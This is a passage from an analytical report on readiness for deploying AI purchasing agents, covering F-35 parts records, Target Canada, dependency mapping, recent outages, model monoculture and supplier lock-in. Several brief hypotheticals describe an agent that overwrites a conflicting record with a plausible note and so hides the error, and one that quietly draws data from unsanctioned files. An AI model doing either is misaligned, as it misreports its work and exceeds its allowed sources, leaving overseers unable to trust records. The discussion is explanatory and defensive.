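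According to Dayton Daily News' *GAO*, the programme office responded in 2023 that it knew where the "vast majority" of its parts were. However, Breaking Defense (2023) quotes GAO's warning that the $85 million may not reflect the full losses, because the office had no independent record of the pool. Three years later, the office still did not know what had become of the parts. Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Doesn't Know How Many F-35 Parts It Owns* (2026) reports that the contractor has since filed about $28 million in losses going back to 2012, and that officials cannot tell whether any of these belong to the $85 million. Without a reliable starting count, the office cannot use reported losses to work out how many parts remain.

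### Target Canada

As far as public reports show, no AI agent has yet acted on the F-35's property records. The American retailer Target, however, connected poor records to automated ordering in Canada, and its business there failed. It opened its first Canadian stores in March 2013 and had 133 when it announced its withdrawal in January 2015, expecting a pre-tax loss of about $5.4 billion.

Joe Castaldo's *The Last Days of Target* (Canadian Business, 2016), which draws on interviews with former employees, traces much of Target's trouble in Canada to errors in product data. Staff under heavy deadline pressure entered details for about 75,000 products into a new SAP system. They typed dimensions in inches where the system expected centimetres, confused width with height and left fields blank. Former employees put the accuracy of the data at about 30%, compared with 98% to 99% in Target's US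 system.

The ordering and distribution software used these entries, so goods arrived that did not fit the space planned for them. Warehouses filled up while many store shelves stayed empty. Bad data was only one cause. Target had no Canadian sales history, so its planners assumed sales like those of established US stores, and correct dimensions would not have fixed those forecasts.

Castaldo also describes how staff hid the shortages. The system could automatically order more of a product when a store ran low. Managers judged the analysts responsible for this by the share of their products in stock. Some analysts switched off automatic ordering for certain items so that the system would stop reporting those items as out of stock, which improved the analysts' scores while the shelves remained empty.

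Target's software followed fixed rules and had no language model. A language model might well have flagged a 19-inch toothbrush as an error, which is a serious argument against waiting for clean data before bringing in agents.

### Can agents clean the records themselves?

Language models are good at one part of this job, deciding whether differently worded records, such as "flt, oil, 3/4in" and "oil filter 19 mm", describe the same product. Ralph Peeters, Aaron Steiner and Christian Bizer tested this in *Entity Matching using Large Language Models* (2025), mainly on product listings from online shops. With few or no examples, the best models did about as well as older models trained on thousands of labelled pairs, and they did better on products they had not seen before.

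Correcting wrong values is harder. In *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets* (2025), Tommaso Bendinelli, Artur Dox and Christian Holz introduced errors into several public datasets and gave a language model programming tools to repair them. The model fixed values that made no sense given the rest of their row, but it struggled with errors that only showed up across many rows, such as a group of values all shifted in one direction.

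Models have improved a great deal since then and would probably score higher on both tests now. But even a better model cannot find the number of filters on a shelf in a database that does not contain it. An entry of 60 is plausible even when the true figure is 30. Agents can repair errors from the data alone only when those errors contradict something else in the data, and neither experiment checked a repair against a physical count.

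An agent may also damage records that were right. Suppose it checks 10,000 records, finds 90% of the wrong ones, correctly repairs 90% of those, and mistakenly changes 2% of the right ones.

| Wrong before | Repaired correctly | Right entries spoiled | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 405 | 190 | 285 |
| 100 (1%) | 81 | 198 | 217 |

The same agent nearly halves the errors in the poorer database and more than doubles them in the better one. At these rates, it reduces errors only when the initial error rate is above about 2.4%. An organisation that does not know its own error rate cannot tell whether the agent would reduce errors or add to them.

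A repair can do lasting harm by removing the evidence of an error. Suppose a shelf holds 30 filters, and the contractor's record lists 30 but the depot's lists 60. The mismatch is the only evidence that something is wrong. If an agent copies 60 into the contractor's record, with a plausible note about a late update, later comparisons will find no fault. The measured error rate falls, even though both records are now wrong. Analysts at Target did something similar by hand. F-35 officials did so on a smaller scale when, according to Bureaucracy Times, they approved stock adjustments for losses without following up, even when the forms were incomplete.

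Agents can clean data without this effect if they record each correction as a proposal beside the original value, with its source and date, and leave the original in place until a person confirms the change. An ordering agent should then be able to distinguish figures that someone counted from figures that another agent inferred. Agents can also list suspicious entries for staff to count first. This is probably the best use of them at this stage, because it sends people to the shelves where errors are likely.

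### Measuring the error before agents act

Staff need to check a random sample of entries against the goods, to find stock that exists only in the database, and a random sample of goods against the entries, to find stock that the database lacks. GAO found that the F-35 programme's inventories did neither check adequately, although the programme office has spent at least $17 million on them since fiscal 2020. For the 2025 count, the office used data from a contractor whose property system the Defense Contract Management Agency had rated "disapproved", Bureaucracy Times reports. Duncan writes that defence auditors are working on a first full inventory and hope to finish by March 2027.

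A sample is enough to decide whether an agent may act, provided staff draw a separate one for each site and each kind of item. A single random sample of 400 from the 26 million F-35 parts would most likely contain none of the 17,000 valuable parts missing from the records. Counting 400 parts at one tidy warehouse would reveal little about the other 700 sites.

Next, staff compare records of the same item across systems. This requires a shared identifier, such as a serial number for the individual part or a National Stock Number for the type. In a file that one contractor submitted in December 2025, only 29% of F-35 records had a serial number and only 43% had a stock number. Records with neither can be matched only by description, which is slower and less certain. Agreement between two systems is also weak evidence of accuracy if one copies the other. For example, the government's quarterly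 upload will match the contractor's database even if the contractor is wrong.

Then they work out an error rate for each field, because an agent may use some fields and not others.

| Field | How staff can check it | What an agent may do if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Count the bin | Order too late, too early or never |
| Identity | Read the label on the part | Order the wrong part, or count one part twice |
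| Location | Look in the recorded place | Promise stock from an empty shelf |
| Condition | Inspect the part and its tag | Allocate a broken part |
| Price and unit of sale | Compare with recent invoices | Exceed its budget, or order boxes in place of single items |
| Delivery time | Compare with past deliveries | Reorder too late |

An incorrect price can make a spending limit ineffective. Almost 6% of the records in the December 2025 file gave a cost of one cent or less. If an organisation capped an agent's orders at $10,000 each, the agent could still order a million parts listed at one cent each, whatever they really cost.

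Sometimes a record has no field for the information that matters. In 2026 a shipment of F-35 parts on its way from Australia to the United States ended up in Hong Kong. Stambaugh and Whiteman (2026), in *Australia confirms F-35 fighter jet parts were mistakenly diverted to Hong Kong*, report that Australia's defence minister called it a mistake, and by late September neither government had suggested that Beijing arranged the diversion. DefenseHub (2026), in *F-35 Parts Were Diverted to Hong Kong*, separates this from what unnamed people told Bloomberg, that a canopy and a weapons-bay door went through South Korea and Chinese authorities then took them. According to Bloomberg's later account, as relayed in Tom's Hardware's *China allegedly intercepted UPS-shipped F-35 parts after employee missed email warning*, a UPS worker missed an e-mail about secure routing and chose Hong Kong because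 it was faster. The warning may never have reached the worker.

If that account is right, the fact that should have decided the route was in an e-mail, not in the data the worker used to choose it. An agent told to find the quickest route, without that e-mail, would have had the same reason to pick Hong Kong. Staff who check the records should therefore ask experienced planners which restrictions they know only from memory or e-mail, and add these as fields.

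The last step is to set a maximum error rate for each kind of item, above which agents may only advise. The rate should depend on how many bad orders the organisation can handle. If an agent will place 1,000 orders a day and the depot can handle 20 bad ones, at most 2% of the records may be wrong, meaning that they overstate the stock by more than the safety stock. A sample of 400 with 8 wrong records gives exactly 2%, but the true rate could easily be as high as 3.6%. To be reasonably sure that the true rate is below 2%, staff should find no more than 3 wrong records in the 400.

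If the sample fails, the agent can still recommend orders, and a planner checks the shelf before releasing the expensive ones. If it passes, the counts should continue, though less often, because the agent's own transactions are now changing the records. By this standard, the F-35 parts pool is not ready for an agent that places orders by itself, since more than half the entries in the contractor's file lack the stock number an order would need.

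## Finding hidden dependencies before connecting agents

An agent that works from accurate records can still fail when something else it needs stops working. Its operators will know about the obvious dependencies, such as the database it reads, but may not discover others, such as the cloud company that hosts a supplier's software, until one fails. Staff can find many of these hidden dependencies beforehand by mapping what each agent needs, then switching things off to check the map.

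### Drawing the map

For example, staff at the depot that issues 4 filters a day could list everything the agent needs to place one order, then ask what each of those things depends on.

| Kind of dependency | What the agent needs | What that needs in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Stock figures from the system of record | Barcode scanners, the site's network, the clerk who enters deliveries |
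| Software | The purchasing system | A database, security software, a yearly licence |
| Cloud service | Cloud company A, which runs the agent | Power, cooling, network lines |
| Sign-in service | The service that confirms the agent's identity | Cloud company A |
| Model provider | The company that runs the language model | Cloud company A |
| People | The buyer who answers the agent's questions | E-mail, a phone, a deputy |

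The first round produces six different names. Only the second shows that the agent, the sign-in service and the model would all stop if cloud company A did. Staff should also look for circular dependencies. For example, if the instructions for repairing the sign-in service are in a folder that requires sign-in, nobody can read them when the service fails.

The map grows quickly, so staff need a rule for when to stop. If every item needed six others, three rounds would produce 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 items. One option is to base the rule on how long the depot can do without the agent. The depot's safety stock of 10 filters lasts two and a half days, so staff could stop at anything they can reliably replace within two days, but would need to keep tracing the dependencies of anything that could be missing for weeks.

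### Ransomware at Blue Yonder, a bad file from CrowdStrike

Blue Yonder sells software for forecasting, automated ordering and warehouse management, so its customers already relied on it for much of the work that firms now want agents to do. On 21 November 2024 it suffered a ransomware attack. TechRepublic's *Starbucks, Supermarkets Targeted in Ransomware Attack* reports that the attackers hit the environment in which Blue Yonder ran software for its customers, but not its service on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Whether customers lost their software therefore depended on where it ran, which a dependency map listing only "Blue Yonder" would not have shown.

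The damage varied even within one company. The British supermarket chain Morrisons lost its warehouse system for fresh food and produce, while its system for frozen and room-temperature goods kept working, according to Logistics Matters' *Blue Yonder responds to ransomware attack* (2024). Morrisons switched to backup systems and ordered by hand, and The Stack described fruit and vegetable shortages in many of its shops. Starbucks used Blue Yonder for staff schedules, and the attack affected about 11,000 of its North American stores, some of which went back to pen and paper, according to ASIS International's *Starbucks, Grocers Revert to Manual Processes After Ransomware Attack*.

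The pen maker BIC told The Record that the outage did not directly affect its operations but that it had some shipping delays. It was making contingency plans with its partners, which suggests a second-round dependency that ran through them. By 12 December, three weeks after the attack, Blue Yonder had restored service for what it called a significant majority of affected customers.

CrowdStrike's security program, which runs deep inside Windows, is even easier to leave off a map, because few planners would name it if asked what their ordering system needs. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent customers' machines a new file of detection rules. The Hacker News (2024) traces the crashes that followed chiefly to a mismatch in inputs, as the rules used 21 but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing input, it read memory outside its limits and Windows crashed. Many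 machines then restarted and crashed repeatedly.

CrowdStrike released the file based on tests it had run in March and withdrew it after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then about 8.5 million machines had crashed. Microsoft estimated that this was under 1% of all Windows devices, but TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines. Some customers had stayed on an older version of the program to avoid untested code, but this did not protect them because they still received new rule files.

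Recovering from the mistake took far longer than making it. Machines caught in a crash loop often could not download the corrected file, so technicians had to repair many by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows programs were back online by 29 July, ten days after the mistake.

### The outages of November 2026

Within a week in November 2026, failures hit e-mail, air travel and banking in the United States. The first, at Microsoft, began on 12 November and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) lists 14 affected services, including e-mail, Teams, file storage and the tool many firms use to build their own small applications. An agent that reads order confirmations from a Microsoft mailbox would probably have received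 few or none during the outage.

The cause was a defect in a July update to the gateway servers, which pass traffic between users and the e-mail service. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the defect went unnoticed because it was worse on machines with many processor cores, and Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on machines with fewer. It did no harm for more than three months, until Teams traffic moved to the same gateway at the busiest time of the North American day, while nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. The final report attributes that lost capacity to planned maintenance.

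When a server froze, its traffic moved to the healthy ones. If 100 servers share the load equally and 14 are out of service, each of the other 86 carries 16% more than usual. If 20 of those then freeze, each of the remaining 66 carries 52% more than usual. At Microsoft, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive within two hours. Restarted servers froze again under the backlog of traffic.

On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours, and airlines cancelled about 12,000, according to Edwards (2026), in *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*. The preliminary cause, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026), was a router that technicians had installed on a faulty fibre line and that could not configure itself. Scripps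 News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026) reports that the router set off a flood of messages that overwhelmed the agency's network. The flood disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports. In Altoona Mirror's *FAA leader explains air disruption to Congress* (2026), the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, says he was surprised that one device in a remote location had such an effect.

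On 16 November, JPMorgan Chase's online banking and payments had problems for several hours. Dina (2026), in *Chase blames a software bug for Monday's US online banking outages*, notes that the fault also hit Zelle, a network for payments between banks. Customers of Bank of America and Wells Fargo reported delays on transactions that involved Chase, so the fault affected people without Chase accounts. The same day, United Airlines lost several software applications for pilots for about 30 minutes.

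#### Was AI to blame?

Many people online suspected an attack by AI. The best-known official to blame AI was Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security. *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an interview in which Mullin said he was "98%" certain that there had been no cyberattack, but that an unnamed contact in the technology industry had told him that programs that write and repair their own code could overwhelm older systems. The AI critic Gary Marcus shared the contact's intuition and doubted that the companies were being fully candid, but neither he nor Mullin offered direct evidence. Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and AI agents as causes of its outage.

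The rival explanation is that AI had found so many security flaws that technicians broke systems in the rush to fix them. Three unnamed people told the Washington Sun that bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA), which had also had a classified network go down, had given members of Congress this account (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, linked the bank and NSA outages to badly applied patches (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*).

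The number of patches makes it plausible that they are behind recent tech outages. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Bank of America added 1,000 contractors to 3,000 of its own staff to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that whoever approves a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches", which fairly describes working without a dependency map.

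The explanation fits some of the outages better than others. Chase blamed a software bug, and an FBI official traced the trouble to a release from earlier that day, which could have been a patch. The FAA was installing a router as part of a project to replace old copper lines. Microsoft's defect dated from July. The cluster may also be partly due to chance. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) cites the outage tracker Downdetector, which recorded its highest weekly total of US problem reports in a year but only three major outages in 30 days, compared with the usual five.

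The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, called the failures separate outages caused by maintenance and technical changes. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, objected in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that nobody had fully explained them. On the evidence so far, an AI attack is unlikely, and hurried patching probably contributed to the bank and NSA failures. Technicians at Microsoft, the FAA and apparently Chase made changes without foreseeing how far the effects would spread.

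### How downtime adds up

Even without such dramatic failures, each additional service an agent needs adds downtime. A service that is up 99.9% of the time is down for about 9 of the year's 8,760 hours. If an agent needs six such services and they fail independently, all six are up 0.999⁶, or about 99.4%, of the time, so the agent is down for about 52 hours a year.

But services often fail together. If all six ran on one cloud and failed only when it did, the agent would lose 9 hours, the same as with one service. The true figure for six services is therefore between 9 and 53 hours, depending on how much their failures overlap.

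A shared cloud has the opposite effect when one supplier serves as a backup for another. Suppose a company can buy the same forecasting service from two suppliers, each up 99.9% of the time, and that faults in their shared cloud cause half of each supplier's downtime.

| Arrangement | Hours a year with no forecasts |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 8.8 |
| Two suppliers with nothing in common | 0.01 (about half a minute) |
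| Two suppliers on the same cloud | 4.4 |

If two suppliers are each down for 0.001 of the year and share no dependencies, both are down at once for 0.001 × 0.001, or one millionth, of the year. If they run on the same cloud, every cloud fault stops both, and the company pays for two suppliers but only halves its downtime. It would do better to ask a prospective backup where its software runs before comparing prices.

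A backup can also cause a failure. Moving Teams traffic to another gateway was a safeguard, but it helped overload the servers that carried e-mail. The map should therefore include the route traffic takes when something fails and how much spare capacity that route has.

Availability percentages like these reflect routine faults and are a poor guide to rare, long ones. A customer that waited three weeks for Blue Yonder lost as many hours as 99.9% availability would allow in 57 years. The day without e-mail would not have harmed the depot, because its spare filters cover two and a half days. But in a three-week outage, the depot would have been 74 filters short if stock had reached the reorder point on the first day and nobody had ordered by hand.

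### Dependencies that agents create

Agents can also create undocumented links during ordinary tasks. Suppose the depot's agent needs a delivery date that the purchasing system lacks. It searches the shared folders, finds one planner's spreadsheet of notes on suppliers, and takes the date from it. If the agent keeps doing this, within a month hundreds of orders may depend on a spreadsheet that the planner could rename, or stop updating when she retires.

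A map drawn before launch cannot contain such a link. Staff can find it by logging every file, database and website the agent opens and comparing the log with the map each week. Where practical, a simpler way to prevent these links is to give the agent access only to sources on the map, and add others once someone has agreed to maintain them. The agent should also have its own account. If it uses an employee's, it can open everything that employee can, and it stops working when the employee leaves.

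Other processes can also come to rely on an agent without its operators knowing. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes this problem for machine learning in general and calls the unknown users "undeclared consumers". Suppose the agent writes its forecast of filter demand to a shared table every night, and a warehouse manager starts using the table to staff each shift. Months later, the purchasing team raises every forecast by 20% as a precaution against winter delays. The orders come out as intended, but the warehouse now overstaffs every shift, and neither team knows why.

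Sculley and colleagues suggest restricting access to a model's output, so that anyone who wants it has to ask. An organisation that has already shared the output widely can give a general warning, withhold it for an hour and see who complains. Both measures matter more with language-model agents than they did in 2015, because an agent's output is often text that any person or other agent can use without a technical connection.

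### Many firms, one model

The model itself is the hardest dependency to see from inside one company, because a competitor, a supplier and the supplier's bank may all use the same one. If the provider updates it, all their agents may change behaviour on the same day. CrowdStrike's faulty file reached millions of machines in 78 minutes, and the problem was obvious because the machines crashed. An updated model might instead begin rounding orders up to full pallets without triggering any alarm.

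Even without an update, agents that share a model tend to make the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalising this concern in 2021. They showed that a scoring rule can be the best choice for each decision-maker and still leave society worse off when everyone uses it, because their errors coincide.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the effect in groups of agents that forecast the answers to 50 questions. The correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide, averaged 0.68 for agents on the same model and 0.40 for agents on different ones. A standard formula converts a correlation *ρ* among *N* agents into the number of independent forecasters they are worth:

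*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten agents on the same model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten on different models to about 2.2. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is about 1.5 for the same model and 2.5 for different ones. In the experiment, ten agents on one model were right 67.6% of the time, against 70.2% for a single agent. The difference is within the margin of error, but the nine extra agents showed no sign of improving accuracy.

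By the same formula, two agents on one model are worth about 1.2 independent judgements, and two on different models about 1.4. These figures come from forecasting questions and may differ for purchase orders, but an agent is still a weak check on the orders of another agent that uses the same model. A fixed rule or a person who has seen the shelf is likely to make different mistakes from the ordering agent.

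*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher error correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the paper defines error as the gap between a forecast and the outcome. When an event surprises everyone, even good, independent forecasters will make similar errors by this measure. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement to expect from independent models, and on which models and questions are compared. The evidence supports treating a shared model as a shared dependency, but it doesn't support any single estimate of that dependency's strength.

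An organisation cannot stop other firms from using the same model, but it can control when its own agents switch to a new version. Providers commonly offer a general model name, which may later point to a newer version, and a fixed name for one version. Staff should use the fixed name where there is one. Before switching, they can run the new version on several hundred past orders and examine every decision that differs from the old version's. The provider will eventually withdraw the old version, so the fixed name only gives staff time to test.

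### Switching things off

Software engineers call deliberate failure tests chaos engineering. Netflix popularised the idea in the early 2010s with a program that randomly shut down the company's own servers. An organisation with agents can start with less risk by running these tests in a copy of its systems that cannot place real orders.

For each item on the map, staff write down what they expect to happen without it, then switch it off and compare. If the map shows no link between the sign-in service and the warehouse labels, but the label printer stops when the sign-in service is switched off, they have found a hidden dependency at a time they chose.

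What the agent does next matters as much as whether it stops. Ideally it stops placing orders and alerts someone, but it may continue with old data. Suppose staff cut off the stock feed after the agent has ordered 40 filters. If the agent then reads records saved before that order, it may buy 40 more every time it runs. It may also keep retrying its request for stock data, and a thousand agents doing this can add to the kind of backlog that froze Microsoft's servers again as they restarted.

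Staff should also slow a service down without stopping it, and watch what happens when it recovers. The tests need realistic equipment and traffic, because weaker test machines hid Microsoft's defect. Once tests on the copy stop producing surprises, the team can repeat the important ones on the live system at a quiet time, with people ready to restore it. Armed forces should preferably run these live tests during an exercise, not an operation.

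These tests cannot find everything. Switching off one component at a time would not have reproduced Microsoft's failure, which needed reduced capacity, diverted traffic and peak demand at once. A map with 20 items has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible sets of three, too many for most organisations to test. Staff can use the map to choose combinations that share something, such as a cloud company or a backup route. They should repeat the tests whenever the map changes, including when the weekly logs show that an agent has started using a new source.

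## Keeping ownership of data and the ability to change supplier

Even when staff have mapped a dependency on a supplier, the buyer may have no practical way to replace that supplier. The F-35 programme has been in this position for more than a decade because mechanics need information that the manufacturers hold. A buyer of AI agents can end up there too if the supplier keeps the logs and instructions that make the agents work. It is cheapest for buyers to settle who owns these before they sign a contract, while suppliers still have to compete.

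### Technical data for the F-35

Technical data are the drawings, measurements, repair instructions and software documents needed to maintain a machine. The buyer of a jet has to negotiate for these documents and for the legal right to pass them to a rival repair shop, because neither comes automatically with the purchase.

In 2014 GAO warned that if the Defense Department did not consider its needs early, critical data might be unavailable or unaffordable years later, when it wanted companies to compete to maintain the jets. GAO recommended a long-term strategy that listed the data rights the government already held, the critical data it still needed and what that data would cost. The department agreed, but in June 2026 GAO reported that the department had still not fully acted on the recommendation.

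The lack of data has held back improvements since. By 2023 the Joint Program Office had planned projects to help military mechanics do more of the maintenance, but many never started. Officials blamed the price of the data and long negotiations with vendors. In 2025 officials and mechanics told GAO that the jets had significant corrosion that military staff could not repair without contractors because they lacked the data. A squadron abroad with such a jet has to bring in a contractor or send the jet to one.

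The programme is now buying the data piece by piece. The office wants about $13.7 billion more for its recovery plan than the services had planned to spend through 2031, and the plan includes some money for technical data. But access to data is the only long-standing problem GAO identified that the plan does not address.

Suppose a data package costs $1 million while three manufacturers compete for a contract, and $5 million once one has won. Buying early pays off if the buyer is more than 20% likely to need the data. A buyer who is unsure can pay less for an option, a clause agreed during the competition that fixes the price of buying the data later.

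### What the incentive fees rewarded

The programme office pays Lockheed Martin incentive fees on top of its base fee for meeting agreed targets. Officials told GAO that the company had a lot of leverage in the negotiations, and that the services' requirements were above what contractors would consider possible. The office therefore accepted thresholds for the full mission capable rate that were well below what the services needed. Meeting the lowest threshold earned the company 40% to 50% of the incentive fee.

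From 2020 to 2023, Lockheed Martin earned over $114 million of about $269 million available in incentive payments, while readiness and parts supply mostly stagnated or worsened. The scheme still paid for results that fell short of the services' minimum.

Part of the payment came from quarterly adjustments, in which the two sides recalculated the rates to leave out problems beyond the company's control, such as delays caused by the services. GAO judged that the reasons for the adjustments appeared valid under the contract. In 19 of 39 performance periods, the adjustment lifted the full mission capable rate over a higher payment threshold. GAO's estimates imply that the unadjusted rates would have earned the company about $60 million, a little over half of what it received.

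A Lockheed Martin spokesperson told Defense News that the company was working with the programme office on "efficient and effective sustainment" and had invested more than $2 billion in advance funding for spare parts. The statement did not address the fees. The programme office accepted GAO's findings.

For 2024 the office rewarded only a measure of parts supply. It set the target at 77%, down from earlier targets of 80% to 82%, although Lockheed Martin had already reached 76% in the last quarter of 2023. The contract for 2025 to 2028 also rewards parts supply alone. Officials argue that the company can control parts better than overall readiness, which also depends on the services. This is reasonable, but Lockheed Martin also plans and manages much of the maintenance, and no fee now depends on how well it does so. The best threshold in the contract, 24% of jets short of full capability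 for lack of parts, is also looser than the programme's own goal of 15%.

The office also had trouble showing how it had calculated the payments. It gave GAO three versions of its fee spreadsheet, and it had replaced the contract's formula without recording the change. This mistake reduced the company's payments by an estimated $3.7 million, but a buyer with such records would struggle to win a dispute over a fee.

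### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The Pentagon had to change an AI supplier quickly in 2026. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, was the first advanced commercial model on US classified networks. It was deployed there through a partnership with the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business.

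The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, an official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the military would find it hard to replace Claude quickly, because rivals were behind in specialised government uses. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth nevertheless declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries. The designation gave the Pentagon and its contractors six months to stop using Claude.

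#### What users had to replace

*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Air Force Times, 2026) reports that Palantir had to change the model in Maven, its platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, and rebuild parts of the software. Maven used prompts (written instructions to a model) and automated workflows built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Military developers lost Claude Code and faced losing agents they had made to sift through data. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, while others delayed the change. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

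The work went faster than that. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had finished months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also called relying on a single model a mistake, regardless of the dispute, because any model may fall behind. In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, seven months after the formal designation.

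Michael had a reason to present the change as a success, and the public accounts do not measure how much work it took or how well the new systems perform. He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude. In March a contractor had told reporters that Claude was the best and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

Even so, the department replaced Claude in months and has not secured the F-35's technical data in twelve years. The main reason is probably that several companies sell capable language models, whereas the F-35's drawings have no alternative supplier. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes how OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash. A buyer who changes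 model provider may therefore face similar restrictions from the new one, and should agree on permitted uses in writing before building on the model.

#### Where the dispute stands

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the government on one of the designations. She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it.

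On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it from doing national-security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

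The ban on Claude in Pentagon work therefore remains. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling threatened all defence contractors. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree.

Contractors had to report and wind down their use of Claude, even if they had no dispute with Anthropic. No clause in their contracts with Anthropic could have prevented this, so a buyer needs a practical way to change supplier as well as good contract terms.

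### Terms to settle before buying an agent

An agent that orders spare parts has much the same components as Maven, and some of them are easier to move to a new supplier than others.

| Part of the agent | Who often holds it | Can a new supplier use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The buyer or the firm that built the agent | Yes, after rewriting and testing |
| Links to the stock and purchasing systems | The firm that built the agent | Yes, if they use documented formats |
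| Logs of past decisions | The agent platform | Only if the buyer can export them |
| A model adjusted with the buyer's data | The model provider | Usually not, but the training examples can be reused |
| Security approval | The authority that granted it | Only in part |

#### Logs, prompts and decision histories

In 2025 the standard business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic gave customers ownership of the text they entered and the text the model produced. But another company often runs the agent and holds the record of what it did. The buyer's contract with that company should therefore provide a full history of each order, including the stock figure the agent received, the versions of the model and prompt, the order it proposed, any change a person made, and the result.

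Suppose the depot with the filters wants to try a rival's agent on last year's orders. If the old supplier hands over only the orders, staff can see that the agent bought 40 filters on 3 May but not that the database showed 50 in stock that morning. The database has changed since, so staff cannot recreate the decision to compare the two agents.

Storing the logs costs little. At 50 kilobytes an order, a depot that places 1,000 orders a day would fill about 18 gigabytes a year. Protecting the logs costs more, because they reveal prices and, for an armed force, which units are stocking up. The supplier may also regard its general prompts as trade secrets. As a workable compromise, the buyer could own everything written specifically for it and pay for the right to keep using the rest for a year after the contract ends.

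The buyer also needs the records in a usable format, such as a structured file with an explanation of every field. An export can still be incomplete, as with the F-35 contractor's file, in which only 43% of records had a stock number. Staff can check the format once a year by loading an export into a system that the supplier does not control. This takes a few days and can reveal missing fields before the buyer is forced to change supplier.

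#### Notice before a model changes

In 2025 Anthropic's published policy promised at least 60 days' notice before the company retired a publicly released model. Terms like this change, so the buyer has to compare the current version with its own timetable. If the depot needs two weeks to run the new model on past orders, four to correct the prompts and six to run both models side by side, it needs 84 days. With 60 days' notice, it would be 24 days short, even if it needed no security approval. If approval took the 12 to 18 months that Saunders estimated, the old model would be retired long before the new one could start.

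The buyer can ask for longer notice, but the provider would have to keep an old model running for a few customers and will probably charge for it. The buyer can instead use a model whose files it holds, which no provider can withdraw. The buyer then pays for the hardware and the staff to run it, and may have to accept a weaker model.

A notice clause that covers only model retirement is too narrow, because an agent may also behave differently after the supplier edits its general prompt, changes a safety filter or alters the way it searches the database. The supplier should announce these changes too, early enough for the buyer to test them. This slows improvement, so the contract should let the supplier make urgent security fixes at once and give notice afterwards.

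#### Testing and repair

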